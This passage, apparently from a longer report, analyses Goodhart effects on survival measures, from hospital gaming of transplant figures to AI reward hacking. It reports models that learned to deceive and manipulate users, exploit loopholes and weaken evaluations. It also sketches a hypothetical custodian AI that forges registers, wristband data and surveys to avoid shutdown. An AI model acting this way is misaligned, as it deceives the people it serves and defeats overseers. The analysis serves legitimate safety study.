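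The figure of 26 per cent is therefore weak evidence that pleasing patients makes them more likely to die. An overseer still can't assume that raising satisfaction would save anyone. Good care may raise both satisfaction and survival, in which case better care would help but friendlier receptionists might raise only the ratings. Serious illness may also raise satisfaction while lowering survival, in which case higher ratings would tend to come from sicker patients. Both could happen in the same hospital, and a correlation between ratings and deaths can't separate them.

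### Why trials count deaths

Medical researchers call extra heartbeats and blood sugar surrogate endpoints: measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. A final endpoint, such as death, is that outcome itself. A simple equation shows why a surrogate can mislead even when it really does affect survival:

change in risk of death = a × b + d

Here a is how far the treatment moves the surrogate, b is how much each unit of that movement changes the risk of death, and d is the treatment's effect on that risk by all other paths. In the heartbeat trial, the drugs raised the risk of death by 4.8 percentage points in total. If suppressing the extra beats had by itself lowered the risk by 1 point, the drugs would have added 5.8 points by other paths.

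*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests checking that a proxy causes the goal before intervening on it. That check would show that b is not zero, but it would reveal nothing about d. Data on untreated patients cannot reveal d either, because none of them have taken the drug.

A trial that counts deaths from any cause directly measures a drug's total effect on survival. If a drug protects the heart but destroys the liver, the liver deaths count too. In the heartbeat trial, there were 37 more deaths on the drugs than on placebo, but counting only deaths from irregular heartbeats would have shown 27 more. Counting by cause also requires someone to decide why each patient died, and that decision can be wrong. The doctors in NICE-SUGAR knew which target each patient had, so it helped that the main outcome did not depend on their judgement of how well a patient was doing. Finfer and colleagues list this among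 the trial's strengths.

The drawback of counting deaths is that it takes many patients and a long time. The NICE-SUGAR researchers increased their planned enrolment from 4,000 patients to 6,100 to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3.8 percentage points. Recruitment and follow-up took about four years. Blood sugar differed between the groups within days, but 28 days after patients entered the trial, the death rates of 22.3 and 20.8 per cent were still too close to rule out chance.

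An overseer faces the same choice. A count of deaths changes only after people have died, whereas a wristband can give a warning while there is still time to help. This is a good reason to keep vital signs as alarms, but a much weaker reason to reward the custodian for normal readings, because the custodian can then satisfy the overseer by changing only the readings.

### How far each measure is from death

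Each step between a measure and death adds a way for an intervention to change the measure without changing who survives, and lets more side effects go uncounted. The three survival proxies can be clearly ranked by the number of these steps.

The headcount is the measure closest to survival itself. Any death, whatever the cause, lowers a correct count of the present residents by one, so a drug, diet or surgery can keep that count up only by keeping people alive.

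Vital signs come next, though their distance from survival depends on how the overseer uses them. Having a pulse at all is close to being alive, but the pulse rate, whether 65 or 95, is a surrogate, much like blood sugar. A custodian that brings everyone's readings into the normal range is running something like the NICE-SUGAR trial on 10,000 people, but without a comparison group to show whether the treatment helps.

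Reported wellbeing is the measure furthest from survival. An overseer who relies on it can detect an illness only after the illness changes how a resident feels and the feeling changes the resident's answer. Many things that change feelings, such as music or a quarrel, usually have no effect on survival. Some fatal conditions cause no discomfort until it is too late to treat them.

This ranking counts the paths, not how easy each one is to use. The register may be causally close to death, but changing it takes one edit to a file, while changing the pulses of 10,000 people takes a great deal of medicine. A headcount is a better choice for an overseer who worries about side effects on the residents, but it helps little if the custodian can edit the register, even if only to tidy it. People who alter figures for their own ends use the same access.

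### What remains when the measure is death itself

Even an accurately recorded death rate can change when patients' prospects barely do, because doctors partly control when a death occurs. In NICE-SUGAR, doctors limited or withheld life-sustaining treatment before about nine in ten deaths, in most cases because death was imminent. The proportions were similar in the two groups, so these decisions do not explain the difference in deaths. But if one hospital had kept every dying patient alive on machines until day 91, its 90-day death rate would have looked excellent. Its doctors might have done this simply because they were reluctant to give up.

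A custodian could do the same with the weekly count, and for longer, by ventilating residents whose brains have stopped working, as the hospital did with Adriana Smith. The ventilator acts on a step between the person's survival and the wristband's reading, so the wristband detects a real pulse that no longer shows that the person survives.

The measure can also miss someone who is alive. Some implanted pumps push blood through the body so steadily that a living patient has little or no detectable pulse. Counting pulses would lead the overseer to classify this patient as dead and the ventilated body as alive.

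If somebody went to look at each resident, the measure would no longer depend on the clerk or the wristband. The visitor would still have to decide whether a warm body on a ventilator is a living resident, and the answer depends on which criterion of death the overseer has chosen.

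## How have institutions judged by survival figures gamed them?

The doctors in the heartbeat and blood sugar trials were trying to save their patients. A hospital that loses money when too many patients die also has a financial reason to raise its survival rate, and some ways of doing so don't help patients. Survival is a useful test of how far such gaming can go, because death seems the hardest outcome to fake. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review of published results for heart and chest surgery, notes that experts widely regard mortality as one of the most objective measures of care, because it is clearly defined and easy to count.

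### Where the motive comes from

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two kinds of adversarial Goodhart. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has an aim of its own and knows that a regulator, their word for the overseer, will select on a particular measure. Their simplest model has two equations:

M = G + ξ

N = H × ξ

As before, M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. H is the agent's goal, and N is the figure the agent uses to choose which options to put forward.

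Suppose the custodian that wants the settlement's power plant can propose designs for new settlements. H is how much control a design gives it over the plant, and ξ is how much the design's register will overcount the living. The custodian proposes only designs with a high N. Some overcount heavily and give it a lot of control, while others undercount and give it less control than it has now. The overseer then picks the design with the highest register count, which rules out most of the undercounts and leaves designs that give the custodian the control it wants. If the errors average zero, N and H are uncorrelated across all possible designs and become correlated only when the overseer selects.

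The other kind is the cobra effect, in which the regulator creates the motive. The name comes from a story about colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed". In the story, British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill, and India ended up with more cobras than before. In the model, the regulator's incentive adds M to the agent's existing goals. Withdrawing the reward removes the reason to breed cobras, but a custodian that wants the power plant will still want it whatever the overseer measures.

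A hospital can raise its survival figures by prolonging treatment to get a patient past the date when survival is measured, or by accepting only healthier patients. Manheim and Garrabrant call the first a normal cobra effect, in which an agent responding to an incentive changes what causes the measure. They call the second a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent only selects cases that score well.

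### Newark Beth Israel

In 2004 a federal inspector general recommended that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, set continuing standards for the survival rates of heart transplant centres. CMS's *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007) set such standards for organ transplants generally. The news organisation ProPublica reported in October 2019 that CMS compared the share of patients alive one year after a transplant with the share its formula predicted. A programme that fell too far short could face an audit, and if the audit found serious problems, Medicare could stop paying for its transplants. Over the previous decade more than 20 programmes had lost Medicare funding, and most had closed.

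Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey gave 38 people new hearts in 2018. Six died within a year, so the one-year survival rate was 84.2 per cent, compared with 91.5 per cent nationally. A seventh death would have lowered the hospital's rate to 81.6 per cent. Luck matters a great deal in a group this small. If every patient had faced the national average risk, six or more of the 38 would have died about 10 per cent of the time, and seven or more about 4 per cent of the time.

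Darryl Young, a 61-year-old Navy veteran with heart failure, was likely to be the seventh death. He received a heart on 21 September 2018, suffered brain damage and never woke up. ProPublica obtained recordings of the transplant team's meetings, and staff who were present confirmed who was speaking. When a cardiologist asked about Young in April 2019, the programme's director, Mark Zucker, replied, "Need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum." That was the date of the next report by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), the federally funded body that tracks transplant results.

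Zucker also told the team not to offer Young's family the option of comfort care until September, when a year would have passed. He called this "very unethical". When another doctor asked whether the family had requested an end to treatment, Zucker said they had not and that the team had not raised it. Freeman reports in a trade publication on hospital risk that the family alleged in a later lawsuit that Zucker also warned that a rehabilitation facility would give Young a do-not-resuscitate order, which would be "a problem for us".

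In the recordings, a surgeon also recalled a lung transplant patient who stayed in the hospital until day 366, went to a rehabilitation facility and died there the same day. Another heart patient, Yosry Awad, had wanted to go home for a holiday weekend. According to his medical record, he would stay until 27 May "to hit his one year anniversary", and three people familiar with his case told ProPublica that he had no medical need to be in the hospital by then. Awad believed the hospital had kept him because of his blood pressure. ProPublica concluded that doctors appeared to have tailored medical decisions for at least four patients to the measure.

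The hospital replied that excerpts from long medical discussions could distort what the speakers meant, and that its programme had met all regulatory guidelines. Zucker's defence, on the recordings, was that "you haven't saved anybody if your program gets shut down". This argument is serious because people waiting for a heart may die if their nearest programme closes. But it holds only if the programme was sound and scrutiny would only do harm.

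Federal inspectors found otherwise when CMS investigated after the story appeared. The agency's December 2019 reports, which ProPublica's *Federal Regulators* describes, detailed ten harmful or potentially harmful events between January 2018 and April 2019. Three heart patients, one of them apparently Young, had suffered brain damage within seven months. After the first two cases, the hospital's own reports recommended reviewing its blood pressure monitoring equipment, but CMS found no evidence that anyone had done so. The agency declared that patients had been in "immediate jeopardy", its most serious level of violation.

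CMS also found that doctors had recorded a poor prognosis for a patient whose details match Young's, but found no evidence that they had told his next of kin. The hospital disputed some of the findings, saying that its records showed repeated communication with the family and that the inspectors lacked the expertise to diagnose the cause of the complications. CMS lifted the "immediate jeopardy" designation after the hospital changed its policies. The CMS findings that ProPublica reports concern safety, consent and communication. The evidence about why the team kept Young alive comes mainly from the recordings and from staff.

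Young died on 12 September 2022. His sister Andrea later sued the hospital and members of his medical team for malpractice. According to ProPublica, she alleged that very low blood pressure during surgery caused the brain damage, that the hospital had ignored its own recommendation from a case a month earlier, and that nobody had asked Young whether he had an advance directive. The defendants had not filed responses in court when ProPublica published its report.

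Young lived for almost four years after the operation, so counting him as a one-year survivor was correct. Aggressive treatment probably prolonged his life, which served the second of the three goals, that the people now alive go on living. Nobody knows whether it served the third, that they live in a way they would accept. The hospital did not require patients to state their wishes before surgery, and staff did not ask his sister about his future care until ten months after the operation. She might have continued the treatment even if they had asked earlier. In August 2019 she was considering a do-not-resuscitate order but was not ready to have his ventilator removed.

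CMS, by contrast, wanted to find out which programmes were failing their patients. A regulator with that goal needs to know about brain damage during surgery, but Young's operation counted as a success under the one-year rule.

### Do deaths jump after day 30?

Heart surgery statistics could show whether other hospitals delay deaths. A common measure of surgical quality is the share of patients who die within 30 days of surgery. If doctors keep dying patients alive until that period ends, deaths should rise just after day 30.

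Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Changes in Survival after Cardiac Surgery*, looked for this in 595,089 American hospital admissions for major heart surgery between 2005 and 2009. They calculated the risk of dying in hospital for each day after the operation and found that the pattern changed at day 6 and again at day 30. The first change probably marks the time when routine patients have recovered and those with complications remain. The second was an abrupt increase in deaths. Maxwell and colleagues found no clear medical explanation for it and raised the possibility that doctors were responding to the 30-day measure, though they did not claim to have shown this. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second change runs from day 20 to day 35, so the increase may have begun well before day 30.

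*Using a National Representative Sample* found no such jump among 1,725,291 surgical patients. The study compared death rates around the deadline at 158 hospitals, each with at least 100 patients who had stayed 30 days or longer. No hospital had a significant change on days 31 to 35, and the combined survival curve showed no visible drop. This is good evidence against widespread, blatant manipulation but weaker evidence against a small effect, because the study used a very strict significance threshold for each hospital, to correct for testing so many, and assessed the combined curve by eye. A small effect confined to heart surgery could also have gone undetected among the other operations.

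The two studies therefore don't settle whether some doctors delay deaths past day 30. If some do, their patients live days or weeks longer, and the death records can't show whether the patients wanted that extra time.

How much a hospital can gain by delaying a death depends on how the measure is defined. Heart surgeons usually count a death if it occurs within 30 days of the operation or later in the same hospital stay. Under that definition, a hospital gains nothing by keeping a patient alive until day 31 if the patient then dies before leaving. It would have to discharge the patient first, as Newark did with the lung patient on day 366.

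A short deadline also misses many deaths that nobody has tried to hide. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator*, a study of seven types of cancer operation in Japan, found that the 30-day count caught between 38.7 and 53.3 per cent of deaths related to the surgery, depending on the operation. Extending the count to between 120 and 150 days caught at least 90 per cent. A later deadline gives a more complete figure and makes it more expensive to delay a death past it, but the Newark case shows that a hospital may be willing to do so for a whole year.

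### Refusing the patients most likely to die

A hospital can also improve its survival rate by choosing whom to treat. Suppose a surgeon sees 90 ordinary patients, who each have a 2 per cent chance of dying if they have surgery, and ten very sick ones, whose chance of dying is 20 per cent with surgery and 50 per cent without it. If the surgeon operates on all of them, 3.8 patients will die on average, and the published death rate will be 3.8 per cent. If the surgeon turns away the ten very sick patients, the published rate falls to 2 per cent, but on average five of those ten will die instead of two, so total deaths rise from 3.8 to 6.8.

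In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing "report cards" on deaths after heart bypass surgery. These counted only patients who had the operation, so they left out anyone surgeons refused. The economist David Dranove and his colleagues (2003) instead used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to look at patients at risk of needing heart surgery. They concluded that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients and that outcomes had become worse overall, particularly for sicker people, even though the report cards also helped to match patients with suitable hospitals.

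The size of the effect is less certain than that conclusion suggests. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, describes the evidence for a rise in average mortality as statistically marginal, and the estimated rise was less than half a percentage point. Nor does public reporting always raise mortality. In Cleveland, which had its own reporting programme, mortality fell at about the same rate as in the rest of the state. *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a study of heart surgery in England, mentions the same worry that surgeons avoid high-risk patients.

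Refusing patients is the most harmful way to game a survival figure if Dranove and his colleagues are right. It works against the second goal because the published rate improves while fewer people live, and against the third because many of those refused would have accepted the risk. However, some very sick patients are better off without surgery, and a surgeon who refuses them for that reason is practising good medicine. The published rate is the same whether a surgeon refuses a patient for that reason or to improve the figure.

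Worries about refusal led CMS to change its transplant rules. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Regulatory Provisions To Promote Program Efficiency* (2019) stopped requiring existing programmes to meet survival standards to keep their Medicare approval, though new programmes still had to meet them. The agency said the old requirement might have led programmes to avoid certain patients and had left many organs unused, in a statement quoted in Relias Media's *CMS Publishes Final Rules to Reduce Regulatory Paperwork Burdens*. The change wasn't a response to Newark, because CMS published the rule on 30 September, days before ProPublica's first story.

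Some commenters on the proposal asked how CMS would now identify bad programmes. The agency answered that survival figures would stay public and that it would inspect each programme's own quality reviews and investigate complaints. The Newark case shows a weakness in relying on complaints. When CMS inspected the hospital, it noted that the internal hotline and ethics team had received no complaints about transplant patients. The outside investigation began because staff had gone to a journalist.

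The national transplant network had its own test based on one-year survival. OPTN's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring* describes the four measures that replaced it between 2022 and 2024:

- how often transplanted organs fail in the first 90 days
- how often they fail between day 90 and day 365, among those that lasted 90 days
- how often a programme accepts the organs it is offered
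- how many patients die while on its waiting list

The last two measures discourage caution, because a programme now scores worse if it turns down too many organs or leaves patients waiting. All four are risk-adjusted, so the network compares each programme's results with those it would expect for similar patients and organs. For example, livers from donors whose hearts had stopped are about 60 per cent more likely to fail than livers from brain-dead donors, so a programme that uses many of them has a higher expected failure rate. The network acknowledges that it can't adjust for every risk. A programme can also still refuse to put a very sick patient on its waiting list, in which case the patient's death won't count against it.

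These changes do much less to address what happened to Young. An organ counts as failed if its recipient dies, but Young's new heart was still beating at day 90 and day 365, so he would have counted as a success on both of the first two measures. The network has in effect added a second deadline. SRTR's *Technical Methods for the Program-Specific Reports* shows that the registry also still reports first-year patient survival for each programme. To detect cases like Young's, an overseer would need to ask what condition the survivors are in and whether they or their families have agreed to the treatment.

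### The dead who stay on the books

False records raise a count of the living without keeping anyone alive longer. In July 2010, officials in Tokyo tried to visit Sogen Kato, whom records listed as the city's oldest man at 111. Police found his mummified body at home. He had been dead for about thirty years, and police arrested two of his relatives on suspicion of pension fraud.

This case prompted checks across the country, which found the 234,354 untraced people that Newman cites. According to Japan's justice ministry, 884 of them would have been at least 150 years old. The health ministry, which did not use the family registers, counted 44,449 living centenarians that year. Many of the untraced people had probably died in the war or moved abroad without anyone reporting it.

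Some cases involved fraud, but fraud can't explain entries for people who would have been 150, because nobody was collecting their pensions. Honest mistakes about age, which Newman and the demographers argue over, are a separate problem.

Pension fraud of this kind is closer to adversarial misalignment than to a cobra effect. A pension office uses the record of who is living to decide whom to pay, and relatives who want the money exploit that. The payments aren't meant to encourage families to keep pensioners alive.

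Hospitals can also falsify the timing of a death. Ned Barnett, a former marketing director for a hospital chain, told Freeman that an executive in another region had ordered staff to report all Medicare patients' deaths as occurring after midnight, which let the hospital bill for an extra day. Barnett said his own region refused to do this. This is one man's recollection, but it shows how easily a reported time of death can be changed.

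False records don't lengthen anyone's life, so they serve none of the three goals. They can also do harm, because an office that believes an old person is safe at home has no reason to look for them. But false records are the easiest form of gaming to expose, since a visitor who asks to see the person will discover the fraud. A visit would not have exposed the gaming in Newark, because Darryl Young was alive in his bed, as the hospital's figures showed.

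## Do AI systems tamper with measures of how people are doing?

No experiment has given an AI system real charge of human survival, so there is no direct evidence on whether one would falsify a count of the living, as some pensioners' relatives have done. The nearest evidence comes from language models, AI systems that produce text. Researchers have trained them on ratings from simulated users, scores from other models and simulated regulations. OpenAI has also described what happened when it trained a model partly on ratings from real users. Ratings from users most resemble the settlement's weekly survey, because a system that talks to people can change the answers they give.

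### Training a model on users' approval

Chatbot companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users at no cost, and training on those ratings ought to make a chatbot more helpful. To see how it might go wrong, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users. In each round the model held conversations, the simulated users marked some of them as especially good or bad, and training made replies like the good ones more likely. There were four kinds of conversation:

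- Therapy: a user tempted by something harmful, such as drug use, talks to the chatbot about it.
- Booking: a user asks for a flight or similar booking, but the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure.
- Advice: a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.
- Politics: a user asks about a contested issue in a way that reveals their own opinion.

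Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted that encouragement. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out risks when giving advice, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful after the same training.

In these first tests, every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies. Many real people would rate a therapist higher for telling them an unwelcome truth, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 per cent of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and ordinary advice to everyone else. It distinguished the two groups by their background descriptions, which portrayed some users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The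 result held when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

Two per cent of the settlement is 200 people. If the custodian manipulated them into raising their survey answers from 4 to 10, the average would rise by only 0.12 points. An inspector who interviewed 50 residents at random would have about a 36 per cent chance of meeting none of them.

### What happened when the researchers filtered the training

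Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped but did not solve the problem. In the booking test, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead began talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Travellers will eventually discover that a confirmation was false, but they may never realise that the model mentioned the weather to hide a fault.

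In the therapy and politics tests, the GPT-4o-mini filter could detect much of the harmful behaviour, but the model being trained still learned it from borderline conversations that the filter let through. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data also did little good, even when they made up 75 per cent of it. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on them would have thought the problem was shrinking. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on the standard tests for flattery and abusive language.

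The researchers also asked a therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect what produces the model's reply, so it is poor evidence of intent. But the result suggests that an overseer who read a custodian's explanations might find only concern for the residents.

The main limitation is that the experiment had no real users. The researchers wrote the prompts that made some simulated users reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what training can do if such people exist, but not how many there are. Also, a thumbs-up rates a conversation, while the settlement's survey measures how people feel, so a resident may enjoy talking to the custodian and still answer 3.

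The custodian has years of medical data on every resident, which gives it an advantage over many trained models. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can only exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered real users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and the next day they began restoring the previous version.

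The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

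Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the figures were good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such doubts even when the figures look good.

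This is the company's account of its own mistake, and it omits how many people were harmed and how much of the change was due to the ratings. It also doesn't show that the model planned to manipulate its ratings. For the settlement, it shows that a rating can mislead an overseer even when the data are honest and nobody is working against them. Users' approval of the new version was sincere, just as residents would really feel better if the custodian put a mood-lifting drug in their water.

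### Why researchers in 2022 did not expect tampering

Earlier research had studied optimised scores without expecting manipulation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. One large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller ones trained to imitate it served as proxies. The researchers then selected answers that scored well on a proxy, or trained a model to produce them, and checked how the large reward model scored those answers.

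When they picked the best of many answers, the large model's score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the original model would typically write. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. The proxy's own score kept rising long after the large model's score had begun to fall. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gains wore off more slowly.

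Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect their results to include adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the curve might no longer hold once models could. By 2026 nobody could assume models were still that weak, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that year that some of their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

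In a survey of later research, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort the ways models exploit their scores into four levels. Each has a counterpart in the settlement:

| What the system exploits | Example from AI training | Counterpart in the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features that raise the score | Long or flattering answers | Compliments sent to residents just before the survey |
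| Shortcuts that the score can't detect | Made-up reasoning attached to a correct answer | Drugs that bring down a fever but leave the infection |
| The judge | Errors in places where an automatic grader is known to be weak | Unreported deaths in families the clerk never contacts |
| The tools and channels used for checking | Rewritten tests and altered logs | An edited register or replayed wristband signals |

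The survey describes these levels as escalating as systems become more capable. That may be generally right, but some crude systems have exploited the way people observe them. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### Models that find loopholes

A survival standard, such as the one-year standard for transplant programmes, is usually part of a system of rules. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training models on the outcomes of such rules leads them to exploit the rules. Earlier work they cite, including Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), was about models that learned to satisfy an automatic checker instead of doing the intended task.

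Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated systems of rules in fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two were based on real regulations, without the later amendments that closed loopholes. Twenty more contained invented loopholes, and the other twenty retold those in fictional worlds. The model being trained read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan, and a second model worked out the consequences and scored them. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the researchers' program added a rule against it, and training continued.

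In one of these systems, the model had to get an air traveller to a destination as cheaply as possible. A single plan it wrote exploited nine of the ten weaknesses that later amendments addressed. Across the 32 systems based on real regulations, the main model rediscovered 61 per cent of the known loopholes, and four other models rediscovered between 46 and 52 per cent. About 91 per cent of the strategies the main model found matched a loophole that a real amendment had closed.

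The defences were weak. On three of the systems, the best defence tested reduced the share of loopholes found from 70 to 57 per cent. Penalties up to twenty times larger delayed the first discovery but had little effect on the total found. When the researchers asked the model to check its own strategies, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes.

Training accounts for only part of the headline figure. The researchers recovered 54 per cent of the real loopholes by sampling many plans from the same model without training it. In the fictional worlds, sampling did better than training, by 61 per cent to 52. The real loopholes came from public sources such as news reports and forums, so the models may have already read about some of them. This is less of a concern for the fictional loopholes, and the models still found about half of those. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence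 of a mechanism, not as a measure of real damage, because a language model simulated all the consequences.

Under such rules, a capable custodian might discover, as the team in Newark did, that a patient who dies on day 366 counts as a success. It could do this without forging anything or having any aim beyond a good score.

### Gaming an evaluation and degrading it

In the loophole experiment, the model could not alter the scoring system. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) distinguishes this situation from one in which a system makes the evaluation less effective. In the Goodhart regime, the system shifts effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation rewards, as when a custodian scored on wristband readings neglects the schools. In the Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the system spends part of its effort on making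 its work harder to evaluate. The custodian would be doing this if it gave residents so many interacting drugs that the overseer's doctors could no longer tell what the readings meant.

Wang and Huang prove their main result for the Goodhart regime. The overseer cares about N qualities, the evaluation covers only K of them, and the system has a limited budget of effort with diminishing returns. The system's behaviour gives each quality i a weight of

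λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

where wᵢ is how much the overseer values the quality and rᵢ is how much the evaluation rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the overseer's own values. Whenever K is smaller than N, the overseer gets less than the same effort could have achieved, and the qualities outside the evaluation never get more effort than they should.

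Suppose the overseer values survival and freedom equally, the evaluation covers only survival, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, the best split is 50 each, for a total value of 14.1. If every w and r is 1 and λ is 0.5, the system spends 80 units on survival and 20 on freedom, for a total of 13.4. If λ is 0.9, it spends about 99 units on survival and one on freedom, and the total falls to 10.9.

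If the overseer cares only about survival, N is 1 and there is no other quality to take effort from. Wang and Huang set this case aside because they think every non-trivial task has at least two qualities, but it is a point in favour of a narrow target. However, this only works if the evaluation measures survival itself, and the register only records names.

Wang and Huang also prove that if the number of relevant qualities grows with the square of the number of tools a system has, and the evaluation budget grows more slowly, the share of qualities evaluated falls towards zero. They conclude that the distortion must get worse, but this doesn't follow from their earlier proof. In the example with λ at 0.5, the overseer loses about 5 per cent of the best possible value when the evaluation covers one quality out of two. When it covers one out of a hundred, with the same reward for it, the loss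 is only about 0.5 per cent, because the system treats the other 99 equally.

Wang and Huang present their claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures. They assume that as a system becomes more capable, its work becomes more complex, so evaluation never covers more and may cover less. They then conjecture that a system puts all its effort into the work until it reaches a threshold of capability. Beyond that threshold, further work brings such small returns that the system puts some effort into weakening the evaluation. They also conjecture that, just above the threshold, a more capable system might leave the overseer worse off. They offer partial arguments for both conjectures, but a full proof would need conditions that they have not verified in general.

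The booking model that Williams and colleagues trained with a filter came a little closer to the Campbell regime, because its hints were harder for a judge to recognise than the earlier false confirmations. But the experiment doesn't show that the model put effort into avoiding the judge, since training may have kept whatever passed the filter.

### A custodian that can forge all three measures

The custodian that wants the settlement's power plant needs good figures from the register, the wristbands and the survey until nobody can switch it off. If it also controls the systems that carry the data, it can produce those figures without living residents. It could leave the dead on the register, replay old wristband signals and submit survey answers that resemble each resident's earlier ones. If it were careful, it would also report some illness and a plausible number of deaths, since a settlement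 of 10,000 people with no deaths would look suspicious.

Whether forgery is worthwhile depends on what it costs. Let L be the yearly cost of keeping the residents alive, F the cost of forging the data, p the yearly chance that the overseer notices, and D what the custodian loses if that happens. Leaving aside any other use it has for the residents, forgery pays if

F + pD < L

Suppose keeping people alive (L) takes 100 units of resources, forging the records (F) takes 5, and being caught (D) would lose the custodian 1,000. Forgery is then the better option for the custodian if the chance of detection is below 9.5 per cent. A weak custodian may find it easiest to keep the figures good by keeping people alive, in which case its records would be accurate. As it becomes more capable, forgery probably becomes easier to do and harder to notice. Keeping people alive may also take fewer resources,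 but it will always take some while they need food and air. The point at which forgery becomes the better option resembles the threshold Wang and Huang conjecture, though editing a register goes further than the obscure work they describe.

The experiments support only parts of this story. The booking model did deceive users who couldn't see its failures, but training had pushed both it and the models that found loopholes towards the reward itself. Neither experiment shows a system that keeps its figures good to serve a separate, lasting goal of its own, as the power-plant custodian does.

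### Would a simpler measure leave less room?

Besides keeping the measure secret, Garrabrant's only suggestion in *Goodhart Taxonomy* for dealing with an adversary is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimise it so hard, that the adversary has little or no control over the outcome. He emphasises that this isn't a good plan, but it is the best he has.

His example is a person with a complicated goal that includes going to Mars. If they use a complicated search to find a plan, something in the search might propose building a superintelligent machine that gets them there and also kills them. If they search only for the fastest way to Mars, an adversary in the search can't add anything that makes the plan slower. Building the machine may take longer than building a rocket directly, so the search may choose a faster plan without the machine.

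Survival is also a simple target, but a headcount doesn't rule out unwanted additions in the same way. The count of present residents still alive can't exceed 10,000, so many plans may tie for first place. If a hundred plans keep everyone alive and ten of them also give the custodian the power plant, the headcount gives the overseer no reason to prefer the other ninety.

Scoring the plans by the residents' chance of surviving the next century would distinguish between them more finely. A plan that diverted food or medicine would probably score lower and lose. But a plan that put the custodian in charge of the power plant might make the hospital's electricity more reliable. A search for the highest chance of survival would then favour the addition that the adversary wanted.

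Optimising hard also makes extremal failures more likely. Garrabrant expects the fastest plan for reaching Mars to involve acceleration that no human can withstand and tiny machines that never switch off, so the traveller dies anyway. The simplest plan for the register is a file of 10,000 names. An adversary can add very little to that plan, but it doesn't include any people.

The idea also assumes that the overseer controls the search and that the adversary can only submit proposals. This might be true when an overseer compares designs for an unbuilt settlement, but a custodian that already runs the settlement and conducts the search itself can choose a plan for its own reasons and report that it had the best chance of keeping everyone alive.

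## Can a threshold, a limit on optimisation or a second measure close the gaps?

Most of the failures described so far can happen when a system keeps optimising a measure after further gains have stopped being worth having, even if the custodian never forges its records. The overseer could respond by setting a level that is good enough, restricting how unusual the custodian's plans may be, or checking one measure against another.

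### A level that is good enough

A threshold target sets a level and gives no credit beyond it. In the safety budget, where every ten units of spending halve a resident's yearly risk of death from a starting point of 2 per cent, suppose the overseer asks only for a risk of 0.1 per cent. The custodian then needs

s = 10 × log₂(2 / 0.1) ≈ 43

of its 100 units. About ten residents die each year, compared with one every five years if the custodian spends everything on safety, but 57 units are left over.

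The threshold removes the custodian's incentive to strip out everything else, because once it has met the threshold, it gains nothing by taking the last unit from the school. But the target leaves open who gets the 57 units. The custodian could give them to the residents, leave them in a warehouse or use them for its own computers, and all three would score the same. A custodian that wanted the power plant would use them for that. If the overseer wants the residents to have the units, the target must require it, and the overseer needs a way to measure whether they do.

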